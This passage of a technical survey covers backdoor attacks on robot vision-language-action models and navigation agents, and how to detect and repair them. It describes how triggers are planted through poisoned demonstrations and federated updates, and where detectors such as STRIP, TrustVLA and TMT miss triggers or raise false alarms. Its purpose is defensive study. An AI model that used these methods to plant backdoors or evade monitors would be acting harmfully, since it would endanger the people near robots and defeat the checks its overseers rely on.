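A tester may also encounter the trigger without noticing anything. If the backdoor works in only half of triggered runs, as BackdoorVLA did on the Franka arm, the chance that 500 rollouts contain no successful attack rises to 78%. A robot that completes 90% of its tasks fails about 50 of the 500 anyway, so one more failure would be hard to notice unless someone watched the recording.

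Placing suspicious objects in test scenes would help only if the tester guessed which object was the trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes triggers that fit an agent's normal surroundings but depend on conditions that almost never occur naturally. Defenders therefore also examine how the model was made, or search its weights for signs of a backdoor.

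### When many homes train one agent

In federated training, each participant trains a copy of the shared agent on images of its own home and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them. This protects residents' privacy but also prevents the server's operator from inspecting the training examples.

Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, planted a backdoor in navigation agents trained this way. Their results, from 2022 to 2024, cover two purpose-built navigation networks, EnvDrop and CLIP-ViL. The training had 61 participants, each a scanned house, and the server chose 12 of them each round to train the current model. The attacker controlled five of the 61, so on average one of the 12 was malicious.

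The attack, Navigation as Wish, overlays its trigger, an image of random noise, on one of the views at a navigation point. In the attacker's houses, the trigger appears at about 30% of steps, and the attacker labels the view containing it as the correct choice. The attacker also changes the reward to +1 for choosing that view and −1 for choosing another.

The yoga-ball agent always responds to its trigger with "stop". In Navigation as Wish, the agent instead heads toward whichever view the trigger noise covers, such as a staircase or a bedroom door. An attacker can set a whole route by marking one view at each of several points.

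#### The broken link between instruction and view

These agents use attention, which weights each word of the instruction by its relevance to the current view. When the agent looks down a corridor, the words "walk along the corridor" should get most of the weight. Honest participants all train this link between words and views, however different their houses look. The attacker's triggered examples instead label the view with the noise as correct, whatever the instruction. Attending to the relevant words no longer lowers the loss at those steps, and the attention weights become erratic.

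The server receives only changes to the model, not these attention weights, and the changes differ even between honest participants because their houses differ. A few passes of local training also change the attention layer very little. Zhang and colleagues' defence, Prompt-Based Aggregation, therefore adds two short lists of trainable numbers just before that layer. Zhang and colleagues call the lists prompts, although they contain no text. The defence adds one to the feature of the current view and the other to the features of the words. All participants start each round with the same prompts, train them along with the model and return the changes.

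The server keeps only the sign of each change and computes the cosine similarity between the signs for every pair of participants. In this invented example, each prompt has four entries and participant C is malicious.

| Participant | Signs of the changes | Similarity to the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + + − + | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| B | + + − − | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| C | − + + − | −0.5 and 0 | −0.5 |

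The server combines only the updates of the participants with the highest totals, so C is excluded first. The method depends on most participants being honest, because it excludes those who differ from the majority. Zhang and colleagues also tried comparing the attention layer's own weights, but this worked less well, which supports their view that the difference shows up sooner in a small set of numbers.

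#### How much the defence helps

Zhang and colleagues define attack success as the share of triggered steps at which the agent chooses the view containing the trigger. These rates are for houses the agents had not seen in training, with the R2R and RxR instructions.

| Instructions | Agent | No attack | Attack, ordinary averaging | Attack, Prompt-Based Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | EnvDrop | 5% | 68% | 64% |
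| R2R | CLIP-ViL | 5% | 85% | 76% |
| RxR | EnvDrop | 8% | 66% | 41% |
| RxR | CLIP-ViL | 9% | 73% | 49% |

The attack had little effect on ordinary navigation. CLIP-ViL's clean success rate on R2R, for example, was 53.4% without the attack and 52.2% with it.

The paper's figure of about 40% for the improvement on RxR is relative. The absolute drop is 23 to 25 percentage points, and the drop on R2R is much smaller. The defence weakens the backdoor but does not remove it, since in every case the defended agent still follows the trigger far more often than an unattacked agent does.

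The defence helps more if the attacker needs the agent to follow several triggers in a row. If the steps are independent, CLIP-ViL would follow four consecutive triggers 28% of the time on RxR without the defence and 6% with it. On R2R, the rates would be 52% and 33%.

Several general-purpose defences for federated training made the attack more successful. With Bulyan, for example, the attack's success rate against CLIP-ViL on R2R rose from 85% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Bulyan mistakenly excluding honest participants. If one of 12 participants is malicious and the server drops four honest ones, the attacker's share of the update grows from a twelfth to an eighth.

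When the attacker controlled ten or more of the 61 houses, attack success was close to 100% under every defence tested, including Prompt-Based Aggregation. Attackers who knew about Prompt-Based Aggregation raised their success against it on CLIP-ViL from 76% to 80%. All these tests used a digital trigger. Zhang and colleagues note that a real object used as a trigger would have to look right from several viewpoints, so their attack may not be practical as it stands.

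### Which poisoned demonstrations a check can catch

A developer who collects demonstrations in one place can inspect them for signs of poisoning. Each demonstration contains an instruction, a recording of the scene and a series of actions, and poisoning often makes two of these inconsistent with each other.

In one physical task that Huang and colleagues poisoned, the instruction is to put a toy apple in a blue bowl, but the robot puts a blue cup on a white plate. Anyone who reads the instruction and watches the recording can see the mismatch.

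Watching only a sample is risky, however. If two of the 202 demonstrations are poisoned, as in this task, a reviewer who watches 50 at random has a 43% chance of seeing at least one of them.

Software can find cruder poisoning without understanding the task. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) attacked a small robot arm that picks up a Lego brick and places it on a black square. To make a poisoned demonstration, they added "!Imperio" to the instruction, repeated the first camera image for the whole 15 seconds and replaced every action with the same arm position. A real demonstration would hardly ever have both a frozen image and an unchanging action.

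After training with three such demonstrations among 320 clean ones, the arm completed no tasks when the instruction contained the word. It still succeeded about half the time without the word. A single poisoned demonstration lowered success with the word to 6.7%. But the word also lowered the success rate of a model trained only on clean data to 27.8%, which is the fairer baseline.

Another check compares each action with what happens next. When the DropVLA attacker has relabelled the gripper as open, the images that follow still show it holding the object. The reversed actions in *State Backdoor* conflict with the measured joint angles, if the dataset includes them.

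This check catches edited labels, but not demonstrations in which the robot actually performed the recorded movement. Detecting those requires comparing the movement with the instruction, and that comparison fails if the movement still looks like a reasonable attempt at the task.

The survey by Li and colleagues describes two attacks of this more difficult kind, Clean-Action and SilentDrift. Clean-Action leaves the action labels uncorrupted and relies on tiny disturbances or short pauses that are harmless individually but add up over a long task. SilentDrift produces drift that is smooth enough to look physically normal.

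| Poisoned demonstration | What disagrees | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performs another task, Huang and colleagues | Instruction and action | Good, if someone reviews every recording |
| Frozen image and fixed arm position, Bühler and Schutera | Both differ from any normal recording | Good, even with simple software |
| Gripper label reversed, DropVLA | Action and later images | Good, if the check covers every step |
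| Joint movements reversed, *State Backdoor* | Action and measured joint angles | Good, if the dataset includes the angles |
| Gradual drift, SilentDrift | Very little at any one step | Poor for single steps, perhaps better over a whole movement |
| Small disturbances and pauses, Clean-Action | Nothing obvious | Poor |

These estimates follow from how the attackers make the demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera leave testing such audits to future work, including finding out how few poisoned demonstrations an auditor could detect.

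Searching training demonstrations for the attacker's intended action is more promising than searching for the trigger. A trigger can be as ordinary as a mug on a table or a common starting pose, neither of which is a reason to discard a demonstration. Discarding every recording with an unusual object would also remove much of the variety that the robot needs.

Developers can filter training data for image encoders more aggressively. In a collection of 3 million image-caption pairs, like the one Carlini and Terzis poisoned, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean pairs would raise about 30,000 false alarms, but the developer could delete everything flagged and still have 99% of the data. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two gentler methods for image-text training. SafeCLIP sorts the pairs into safe and risky groups and trains on them with different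 losses, while RoCLIP randomly re-pairs image and caption features to weaken false associations.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes robot recordings that look safe but cause a world model, a simulator learned from video, to generate dangerous demonstrations for robots trained later.

Li and colleagues also list training methods meant to make VLAs safer in general. SafeVLA adds explicit safety constraints to training, and EvoVLA rewards completing meaningful stages of a task. Such methods could discourage some unsafe behavior, but a backdoor breaks no constraint while its trigger is absent, so they have little to correct unless the trigger appears during safety training.

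### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who receives only a model's weights has no training demonstrations to check, but can try trigger inversion, which searches for an input that forces the model to give one particular output.

The method is easiest to understand for an image classifier. The defender picks a class, such as "speed limit", and searches for one small change δ that makes every test image fall into that class:

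search loss = average of −ln p(speed limit | x + δ) + λ · size of δ

The first term is small when the change works on all the images, and the second keeps the change small. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The defender repeats the search for every class. If, for example, a successful patch has to cover about 400 pixels for most classes but only 12 for "speed limit", the difference suggests that someone has trained the model to respond to a tiny patch.

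The search needs a target output. A street-sign classifier has a few dozen classes, and a navigation agent has a handful of options at each point. OpenVLA builds each command from seven action tokens with 256 possible values each, which allows about 72 quadrillion different commands. A defender who suspects a rule about a single token needs only 7 × 256 = 1,792 searches, which would cover DropVLA's command to open the gripper. These single-token searches don't extend to a rule that makes the robot carry a knife across a room.

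*Robot Collapse* (2024) defines a robot backdoor as one that replaces the normal series of actions with one the attacker has chosen. The defender doesn't know this series or even its length. Each command also changes the next camera image, so testing a candidate trigger requires a complete rollout in a simulator or on a robot. Testing one on a classifier requires only a single pass through the network.

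Some backdoors have no fixed output to search for. In Navigation as Wish, the output depends on where the trigger is, and in BadVLA, the attacker doesn't choose a target output.

A possible way around this is to search for a loss of performance instead of a particular action. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) does this for game-playing agents whose trigger is a series of moves by an opponent. It found trigger moves for backdoored agents and none for clean ones. These were not necessarily the attacker's moves, but they had a similar effect on the agent.

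Applying the same idea to camera input would produce false alarms, because clean vision models also fail on some inputs. Yang and colleagues' recoloured furniture stopped an ordinary HAMT agent in about three quarters of test cases. An unrestricted search over object appearance would therefore find an apparent trigger even in a model that nobody had tampered with.

#### AMDET and the features of text encoders

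Wang and colleagues address a related problem in text encoders. Their method, AMDET, doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, the target or the training data. It relies on a side effect of the backdoor. When a sentence contains a trigger word, attention concentrates on that word, and the features of all the words in the sentence become very similar, with an average cosine similarity typically around 0.8.

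AMDET inserts an artificial word into a few thousand ordinary texts and adjusts that word's vector until it has the same effect. Searching over vectors avoids trying real words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a three-token trigger alone would have about 33 trillion possibilities. The search also favours vectors that move the sentence's feature away from both its original value and the feature a trusted older model produces, so the defender needs a related model they believe is clean.

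The search sometimes succeeds on clean encoders too. Wang and colleagues found backdoor features that nobody had planted in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which they call natural backdoor features. To distinguish these from planted backdoors, AMDET changes the vector slightly in various directions and measures how the loss responds. The loss usually rises smoothly in all directions around a planted backdoor, whereas its shape is irregular around a natural one.

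Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean encoders from the CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP families. On average, 91.87% of the encoders it flagged had a backdoor (precision), and it flagged 88.89% of the backdoored encoders (recall). One scan took five to six minutes on a consumer graphics card. In a smaller test against attackers who knew how the method works, recall stayed at 96% or higher.

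The precision depends on half of the tested encoders having backdoors. For CLIP, the published rates imply that AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of the clean encoders. In a public library of 1,000 CLIP encoders, ten of them with backdoors, AMDET would find about nine of the ten and also flag about 129 clean encoders, so about one alarm in 15 would be correct. On SigLIP, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

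Wang and colleagues did not test AMDET on embodied agents. AMDET examines SigLIP's text encoder, but OpenVLA uses SigLIP's image encoder and processes text with its language model, so AMDET would not have examined any part of the model that BadVLA altered. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier method, DECREE, recovers triggers from image encoders and performs well on them, which makes it better suited to checking the encoder that processes a robot's camera images.

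### Removing a backdoor from the weights

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model without finding the trigger. One approach is to prune the model by deleting some of its neurons or connections. Fine-Pruning, a method from 2018, runs the model on clean inputs, deletes the neurons that stay almost inactive, and then retrains the rest briefly on clean data.

In the earlier two-part model, the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning because its input, z₂, is always zero on clean data. For the same reason, pruning would find and remove it.

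Real backdoors are often less separate from the model's normal functions. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) points out that Fine-Pruning works best when the neurons the backdoor needs are consistently inactive on clean inputs. If those neurons also help to recognise cups, they will be active in normal scenes, so the defender will keep them.

Fine-Pruning gave very uneven results on vision-language models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested it against six attacks that train LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL to output a fixed sentence. In one set of tests, attack success after pruning ranged from 0.59% to 86.91% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.17% to 96.88% on Qwen3-VL. The attack with the lowest success rate on LLaVA-1.5 had the highest on Qwen3-VL, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that pruning will work on another.

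*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that pruning the part that connects the image encoder to the language model can damage the match between images and words. It proposes repairing selected channels layer by layer instead. In OpenVLA, this part is the projector, where BadVLA plants its backdoor.

#### Retraining the encoder

CleanCLIP, from 2023, was an early attempt to repair image-text encoders by retraining them on clean pairs. In addition to the usual matching of images with captions, it trains on images and captions separately. The model learns to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph, for example with different cropping or colours, and to two versions of the same caption. The image-only training involves no text, so it can weaken a false link between a trigger patch and a caption about basketball.

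It would be safer to repair a downloaded encoder this way before training a robot's policy on it, because retraining changes the encoder's features and a policy trained on the old ones may no longer work. This happened in *BadVLA* when the attackers left out stage two.

Most of the evidence on repairing complete VLAs concerns ordinary clean fine-tuning. It greatly reduces the success of some attacks, but INFUSE still succeeded 95.3% of the time afterwards. *TMT* also reports a repair by self-distillation, alongside its run-time detector. The pruning results above come from models that answer in text. Pruning might harm a robot's performance more, because small errors in its movements accumulate over a task.

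### What records and signatures can establish

A digital signature is a short code computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the secret key signed it. This check would expose a model that someone altered after signing, for instance with InfrectroRL, which edits a model's weights directly after training.

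A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is clean. If the company that trained the model planted the backdoor, as in the attacks by He and colleagues and in *BadVLA*, it can still sign the result. An honest developer can also unknowingly sign a model that was poisoned through someone else's demonstrations or by SleeperNets running on the training machine.

Provenance records cover more of the model's history, and can list the datasets and their contributors, the encoder and base model, the simulator and the training code. Bühler and Schutera argue that open robotics projects should treat dataset provenance as a central concern. They cite a community collection on the LeRobot platform with 481 datasets and about 22,900 demonstrations. At the poisoning rate of about 1% in their experiment, an attacker would have to contribute around 230 demonstrations. They don't know whether an attack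 on a collection of that size would need that many.

A training record is only as reliable as the people and software that produce it. Even an accurate record can list a malicious contributor, or a simulator that contains Daze, without revealing the threat. It may also miss changes that exist only briefly during training. If training were exactly repeatable, an outside party could rerun it from the recorded inputs, and a different result would reveal interference. But rerunning training is expensive for large models, and the result often differs even without interference.

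Records are most useful once someone has found a problem. If a reviewer discovers a poisoned demonstration, they can use the records to find every model trained on it and the last version from before it was added. If many robots share an encoder, the records can also show which owners to warn.

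## Detection and repair while the robot is running

A run-time detector examines the robot's images or the model's internal values while the robot works. An attacker who uses the backdoor has to show the robot the trigger, so the detector, unlike tests before deployment, doesn't depend on guessing what the trigger looks like. But it has to react before the robot does any harm.

### Why classifier defences transfer badly

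*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggers in image classifiers by laying other images over the incoming one and checking whether the prediction changes. In the paper's example, a backdoored digit classifier predicts "7" whenever a small square appears in the corner. Its predictions vary when a clean "8" is blended with other digits, but if the "8" has the square, it predicts "7" for every blend.

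STRIP measures this with entropy. Each prediction gives class i a probability yᵢ, and the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold, which the defender can set using only clean images. With a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP caught every triggered image on two of three datasets and missed at most 1.85% on the third.

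STRIP works because the trigger forces the same label on any image. Gao and colleagues warn that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on some classes of image.

A triggered robot rarely outputs a fixed label. GoBA's robot needs a different command at each step to fetch the wrong object, and BadVLA doesn't prescribe an action at all. DropVLA comes closest because its trigger always opens the gripper, but the gripper is only one of the seven numbers in a command, and robots also open their grippers in normal work. A clean robot may also give the same command for many altered versions of an image, for instance while its hand moves through empty space, so an unchanged command isn't suspicious by itself.

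*TMT* adapted STRIP to a VLA and calibrated it on three LIBERO-10 tasks. On other tasks, STRIP detected 22.57% of triggered runs for BadVLA, 4% for GoBA and 0.8% for DropVLA. Poor calibration partly explains the GoBA result. STRIP rated a random triggered GoBA run as more suspicious than a random clean run about 94% of the time, but the threshold from the three tasks didn't suit the new ones. When calibrated on clean runs from every task, STRIP detected 80.4% of GoBA runs, with false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

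STRIP also needs several predictions for each image. On a small traffic-sign classifier, checking ten blended images added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds per command, so ten extra predictions in a row would take more than three seconds. *TMT* leaves STRIP out of its physical robot test because STRIP is too slow.

#### Compressing or blurring every image

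A defender could also alter every image to try to destroy any trigger in it. *BadVLA* tested strong JPEG compression and added random noise, and its backdoor survived both. *TrustVLA* repeated these tests on models with BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors, using 500 runs per condition. Attack success stayed at 100% for both attacks on all four LIBERO suites. With no trigger present, the noise lowered the BadVLA model's task success on LIBERO-10 from 94.0% to 85.0%. Compression and noise mostly remove fine detail, which isn't needed to recognise a large patch or a red mug.

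Two methods of repairing the weights did poorly in tests. Resetting the 20% of the model's modules that differed most from those in the original published model left BadVLA's attack success at 99.9% and INFUSE's at 60.1%. After the other repair, Fine-Pruning, an INFUSE model failed all 500 clean runs.

### Removing the trigger from the image

A defender who can find the trigger in the camera image can erase it without changing the rest. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for the trigger by checking which parts of the image the model attended to most. In the early layers of backdoored models, attention was much the same with and without the trigger. In later layers, it moved from the object the robot was supposed to handle to the trigger.

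Their method, Bera, has four steps:

1. Before deployment, collect the features of image patches from successful clean runs and measure how much they vary. At run time, flag every patch whose feature is unusually far from the average.
2. Find the patches that receive the most attention in the middle and late layers, and keep only the flagged patches that are also in this group.
3. Blank out these patches and use a small network to redraw them from the rest of the image.
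4. Pass the redrawn image to the robot's model.

Step 1 measures distance relative to how much each entry of a feature normally varies. Suppose one entry typically varies by 2 and another by 0.5. A patch that differs from the average by 3 in the first entry is 1.5 typical variations away, which is unremarkable. A difference of 3 in the second entry is 6 typical variations, so Bera would flag the patch.

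In step 2, Bera sorts the patches into six groups at each layer to pick out the most-attended ones. Li and colleagues chose six to match the six joints of a robot arm, but it isn't clear why the number of joints should matter for attention in an image.

Tests of Bera on physical robots covered four tasks, including grasping a can and shaking hands. The attacker's target actions included hitting a teddy bear and colliding with the table, and the main trigger was a checkerboard that covered 10% of the view. Averaged over the tasks, Bera reduced attack success from 93.3% to 5.0% on OpenVLA and from 93.3% to 8.3% on DexGraspVLA. Task success without the trigger fell by at most one trial in 30 on any task.

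Bera was better at preventing the attack than at getting the robot to complete the user's task. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed the task in 74.2% of triggered trials, compared with 87.5% for the undefended model without a trigger. Bera also worked less well when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which blended in with the other objects in the scene. That is a concern for triggers such as vases and kitchen knives, which may also blend in.

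#### TrustVLA's uncertainty score

TrustVLA also finds and erases a visual trigger, but before erasing anything, it checks that hiding the suspected region brings the model closer to normal. The defender needs access to the model's internal values and a few clean runs, but no triggered examples.

The first step gives every image patch an uncertainty score at every layer. Fu and colleagues feed the patch's internal values into the model's output stage, as if the model were about to choose a token at that point. This produces a number for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Exponentiating these numbers and adding them up gives the patch's total evidence, E, and its uncertainty is

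uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

The uncertainty is close to 0.5 when there is almost no evidence, and it falls towards zero as evidence grows. The following invented example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and a trigger that multiplies the evidence by ten everywhere.

| Patch | Evidence, clean | Uncertainty, clean | Evidence, triggered | Uncertainty, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4 | 0.33 | 40 | 0.08 |
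| Table | 12 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.03 |
| Wall | 24 | 0.13 | 240 | 0.02 |

In the clean image, the highest and lowest uncertainty differ by 0.21. With the trigger, they differ by 0.07, so the cup no longer stands out much from the wall.

Fu and colleagues found this loss of contrast, which they call epistemic homogenization, in both BadVLA and INFUSE models. They suggest that the trigger adds a common signal to all patches, which masks the differences between them. They also report a second internal signature, attention reallocation. Patches around the trigger rank higher for attention in the late layers than they do on average across all layers, even if other patches still receive more attention overall.

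The alarm score adds up several measurements, each relative to its normal range in clean runs. It rises when uncertainty is unusually low, evidence is unusually high, or the differences between patches in the first layer are unusually large. The alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold set from clean runs.

#### The masking test

After an alarm, TrustVLA takes the patches whose attention has risen most in the late layers and groups them into candidate regions of up to 16 patches (about 6% of the image). It hides each region in turn and recalculates the alarm score.

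Suppose the threshold is 5, the score is 9, and the candidate regions are the cup the robot has to pick up and a red mug. Hiding the cup lowers the score to 8.7, while hiding the mug lowers it to 3. TrustVLA accepts a region only if hiding it brings the score below the threshold, so it picks the mug. Attention alone could easily have led to the cup, since a robot is likely to attend to the object it is about to grasp. If several regions pass, TrustVLA weighs the drop in the score against the area it would have to remove.

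It then fills in the region from its surroundings (inpainting) and passes the new image to the robot's model. If no region passes the test, the intended response is to halt.

The table gives the results for OpenVLA. Without a defence, the robot completed no triggered tasks. "Attack success" is the share of tasks completed without the trigger that the robot fails when the trigger is present.

| Suite | BadVLA: triggered tasks completed | BadVLA: attack success | INFUSE: triggered tasks completed | INFUSE: attack success |
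|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 0.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| Object | 90.6% | 8.5% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| Goal | 88.6% | 9.4% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 84.0% | 9.5% | 86.6% | 6.3% |
| Average | 90.2% | 7.0% | 93.7% | 2.2% |

The INFUSE result is encouraging because that backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, which is the repair most users would try.

TrustVLA raised an alarm in 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and in none of 4,000 clean ones, so most of the remaining failures happened after detection. When Fu and colleagues gave the system the true position of BadVLA's trigger, the robot completed 96.1% of triggered tasks on average, compared with 90.2% when the system had to locate the trigger itself. The difference comes mainly from the system hiding the wrong area, or too much or too little of the right one.

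The zero false-alarm rate depends on good calibration. In a separate test on stored measurements, 17.2% of clean samples set off an alarm when the threshold was calibrated on five clean samples. With 40 samples, the rate was 2.5%.

On clean runs, TrustVLA added 6 to 21 milliseconds to each call to the model, which otherwise took a little over 100 milliseconds. On triggered runs, it added an average of 16 to 50 milliseconds, but it searched for a region in only 3% to 8% of calls, so each search must have taken about 0.4 seconds. A slow arm can probably wait that long, but the pause is too long for a robot catching a falling object.

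#### A physical arm, and objects that are still there

Fu and colleagues also ran TrustVLA on a physical arm with a π0.5 model and a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple wooden block. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 runs.

| Model and condition | Strawberries into a bowl | Stacking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
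| Backdoored model, trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored model, trigger, TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored most of what the backdoored model could do. On the strawberry task, that was much less than the clean model could do.

When the trigger is a real object, such as a knife or a glass vase, erasing it from the image creates a new danger because the robot can no longer see it and may knock into it. A separate collision check that uses the original image would reduce this risk, but neither TrustVLA nor Bera includes one.

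Fu and colleagues limit their claims to visual triggers that occupy a compact part of the image. They don't expect TrustVLA to repair an image with a coloured filter over the whole view, or one in which the trigger is an object the task requires. A trigger word or a starting pose leaves nothing in the image to erase. The claims also exclude attackers who design the backdoor with TrustVLA in mind. In a small test of such an attack, with 50 runs per setting, TrustVLA still detected every triggered run, but the researchers present the test only as a diagnostic.

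### Watching how the model processes an image

TrustVLA's evidence comes from tests with BadVLA and INFUSE that measured only whether the robot failed its task. When a robot competently carries out the wrong task, the model's internal values may look much more normal. *TMT* presents a detector that aims to catch such cases too. The detector learns what these values look like in clean runs and has two branches that check different things.

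The token manifold branch checks the features that enter the language model, taking into account the features from the previous call. It uses a small network trained by flow matching, the method that some VLAs use to generate movements. For a normal feature, the network should output roughly the same feature with its signs reversed, so adding the two should give almost zero. The score is the average squared entry of this sum. If the feature is (2, 1) and the network outputs (−1.9, −1.1), the sum is (0.1, −0.1) and the score is 0.01. If an unfamiliar feature (5, −3) produces (−3, 1), the sum is (2, −2) and the score is 4. The branch works only if the network is bad at reversing the signs of features unlike those in its training data.

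The latent transition branch checks how the language model changes those features from layer to layer. Another small network learns from clean runs to predict each change. If an actual change differs greatly from the prediction, the model may be following a path that only the trigger activates. TMT raises an alarm when either branch's score exceeds its threshold.

The latent transition branch monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, and TMT needs a suspicious run to choose that pair. The token manifold branch flags such runs while the robot performs familiar tasks. If the layer-by-layer changes in a flagged run are also abnormal, TMT treats the run as a confirmed incident, without a person checking that a trigger was present, and from then on monitors the layers with the largest deviation. The results on new tasks therefore describe a detector that was set up using an earlier run in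 which the backdoor was triggered on a familiar task. If a robot first encountered the trigger during an unfamiliar task, TMT would not yet have chosen which layers to monitor.

#### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The main test uses OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-10, with detectors trained on clean runs of three tasks and tested on other tasks. The delay is the average number of model calls between the trigger's appearance and the alarm, counting only runs in which an alarm followed the trigger.

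| Attack | Detector | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs with a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | TMT | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| BadVLA | TrustVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
| GoBA | TMT | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| GoBA | TrustVLA | 18.00% | 50.86% | 12.06 |
| DropVLA | TMT | 73.60% | 0% | 5.68 |
| DropVLA | TrustVLA | 0.40% | 0.40% | no alarm after the trigger |

On new tasks, TMT's success came almost entirely from the latent transition branch. The token manifold branch alone detected 0.57% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs, compared with 95.4% and 100% after training on clean runs from all the tasks. It seems to have learned what particular tasks look like, so it is of little use on tasks that look different.

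The threshold was again the problem for DropVLA. Almost every triggered run scored higher than every clean run, so a lower threshold would have caught nearly all the triggered runs without false alarms. But a defender who has never seen a triggered run cannot know how far to lower it.

The delay also matters more for some attacks than for others. At eight commands per call, a delay of 5.68 calls is about 45 commands. DropVLA makes the gripper open almost at once, so the object has probably fallen by the time of the average alarm. Under GoBA, the robot still has to grasp the wrong object and carry it somewhere, so even a late alarm could prevent the worst harm.

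*TMT* calls its comparison with other detectors post hoc, which usually means that the researchers chose the analysis after the experiments. They also adapted the rival methods themselves and had an interest in their own method winning. The comparison does confirm that TrustVLA detects BadVLA well, and TrustVLA's weakness against DropVLA is plausible because part of that trigger is a word. It is harder to explain why TrustVLA raised false alarms on half of the clean GoBA runs, when it had raised none in 4,000 clean runs in its own evaluation. The change of tasks may be part of the reason, since TrustVLA's designers had calibrated it on the same family of tasks they used in that evaluation.

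On a physical WidowX arm running π0.5, the researchers trained TMT on two pick-and-place tasks and tested it on two others, with 30 runs per task. An aubergine in view made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms, while TrustVLA detected none and raised false alarms in 8.33% of clean runs. But random network distillation, a general method for spotting unusual inputs, matched TMT's result using only the robot's joint readings. In simulation, it had caught 0.57% of GoBA runs. The physical test was probably too easy to show whether TMT's more complex approach is necessary.

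Attackers can also adapt to evade detection. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports backdoors that several detectors mostly missed, although some checks of the robot's behaviour still flagged them.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

A false-alarm rate of 8.57% may sound tolerable next to a detection rate of 83.43%. Whether it is depends on how often triggers occur. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains a trigger. Among the other 9,999, TMT would raise

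9,999 × 0.0857 ≈ 857 false alarms,

and it would detect the triggered rollout with a probability of 0.83. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. A robot that performs 500 tasks a day would stop for nothing about 43 times a day, and its owner would soon turn the detector off.

The table repeats the calculation for the other results. If a test produced no false alarms, the range goes up to the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the number of clean runs at 95% confidence. *TMT*'s percentages suggest 250 clean runs for DropVLA.

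| Detector and attack | False alarms observed | Expected false alarms in 10,000 rollouts | Expected true detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT, GoBA | 8.57% | 857 | 0.83 |
| TMT, BadVLA | 0.57% | 57 | 1.00 |
| TMT, DropVLA | 0 in 250 | 0 to 146 | 0.74 |
| TrustVLA, BadVLA | 0 in 2,000 | 0 to 18 | 0.99 |

Even the best of these results is compatible with 18 false alarms for each real one. For half of its alarms to be real, TMT would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.008% at its GoBA detection rate. Demonstrating a rate that low would take around 44,000 clean rollouts with no alarms, far more than any of these studies ran.

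The assumption of one trigger in 10,000 is only an illustration. Most robots run models with no backdoor, so every alarm they raise is false. But an attacker who has got a backdoored model into a building may show the trigger many times, and then several alarms around the same object would be much stronger evidence than one.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

Stopping the robot when the detector finds a trigger may be what the attacker wants. The yoga-ball agent's target action is to stop, and BadVLA's attacker needs only a failed task. If warehouse robots halt whenever they detect a trigger such as a red mug, someone can still stop work by leaving one on each shelf. A halted arm is much safer than one that moves unpredictably, so detection still helps. But an attacker who finds an ordinary object that causes false alarms could stop the robots without a backdoor.

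Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm that holds a cup over a table can freeze, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step falls over, and an arm that has just lifted a hot pan over someone's hand needs to move away before it stops. The safe response therefore depends on what the robot is doing, and the suspect model shouldn't choose it. A separate controller could limit speed and force, keep the gripper closed and move it to a position the owner has marked as safe. Keeping the gripper closed would counter DropVLA if the alarm came early enough.

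A false alarm disrupts the task less with TrustVLA, which erases the flagged region of the image and lets the robot continue, because the robot may still finish. This makes the approach attractive at realistic trigger rates, when most alarms will be false. It is a poor choice near people, because after an alarm the robot acts on an edited image, using a model that may have a backdoor.

A more cautious owner could have the robot only pause and save its recent images at the first alarm. Someone could then repeat the task with and without the suspicious object, at low speed and with nobody nearby, and run a clean model on the same scenes for comparison. Until these tests are done, the robot could use a model from an unrelated source.

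### Repairing the model once the trigger is known

Knowing the trigger makes a repair possible. *TMT* describes a repair called self-distillation, which needs no clean model for reference because a backdoored model already behaves properly when the trigger is absent. A frozen copy of the backdoored model acts as the teacher, and a second copy, the student, learns to give the teacher's trigger-free answers even when the trigger is present.

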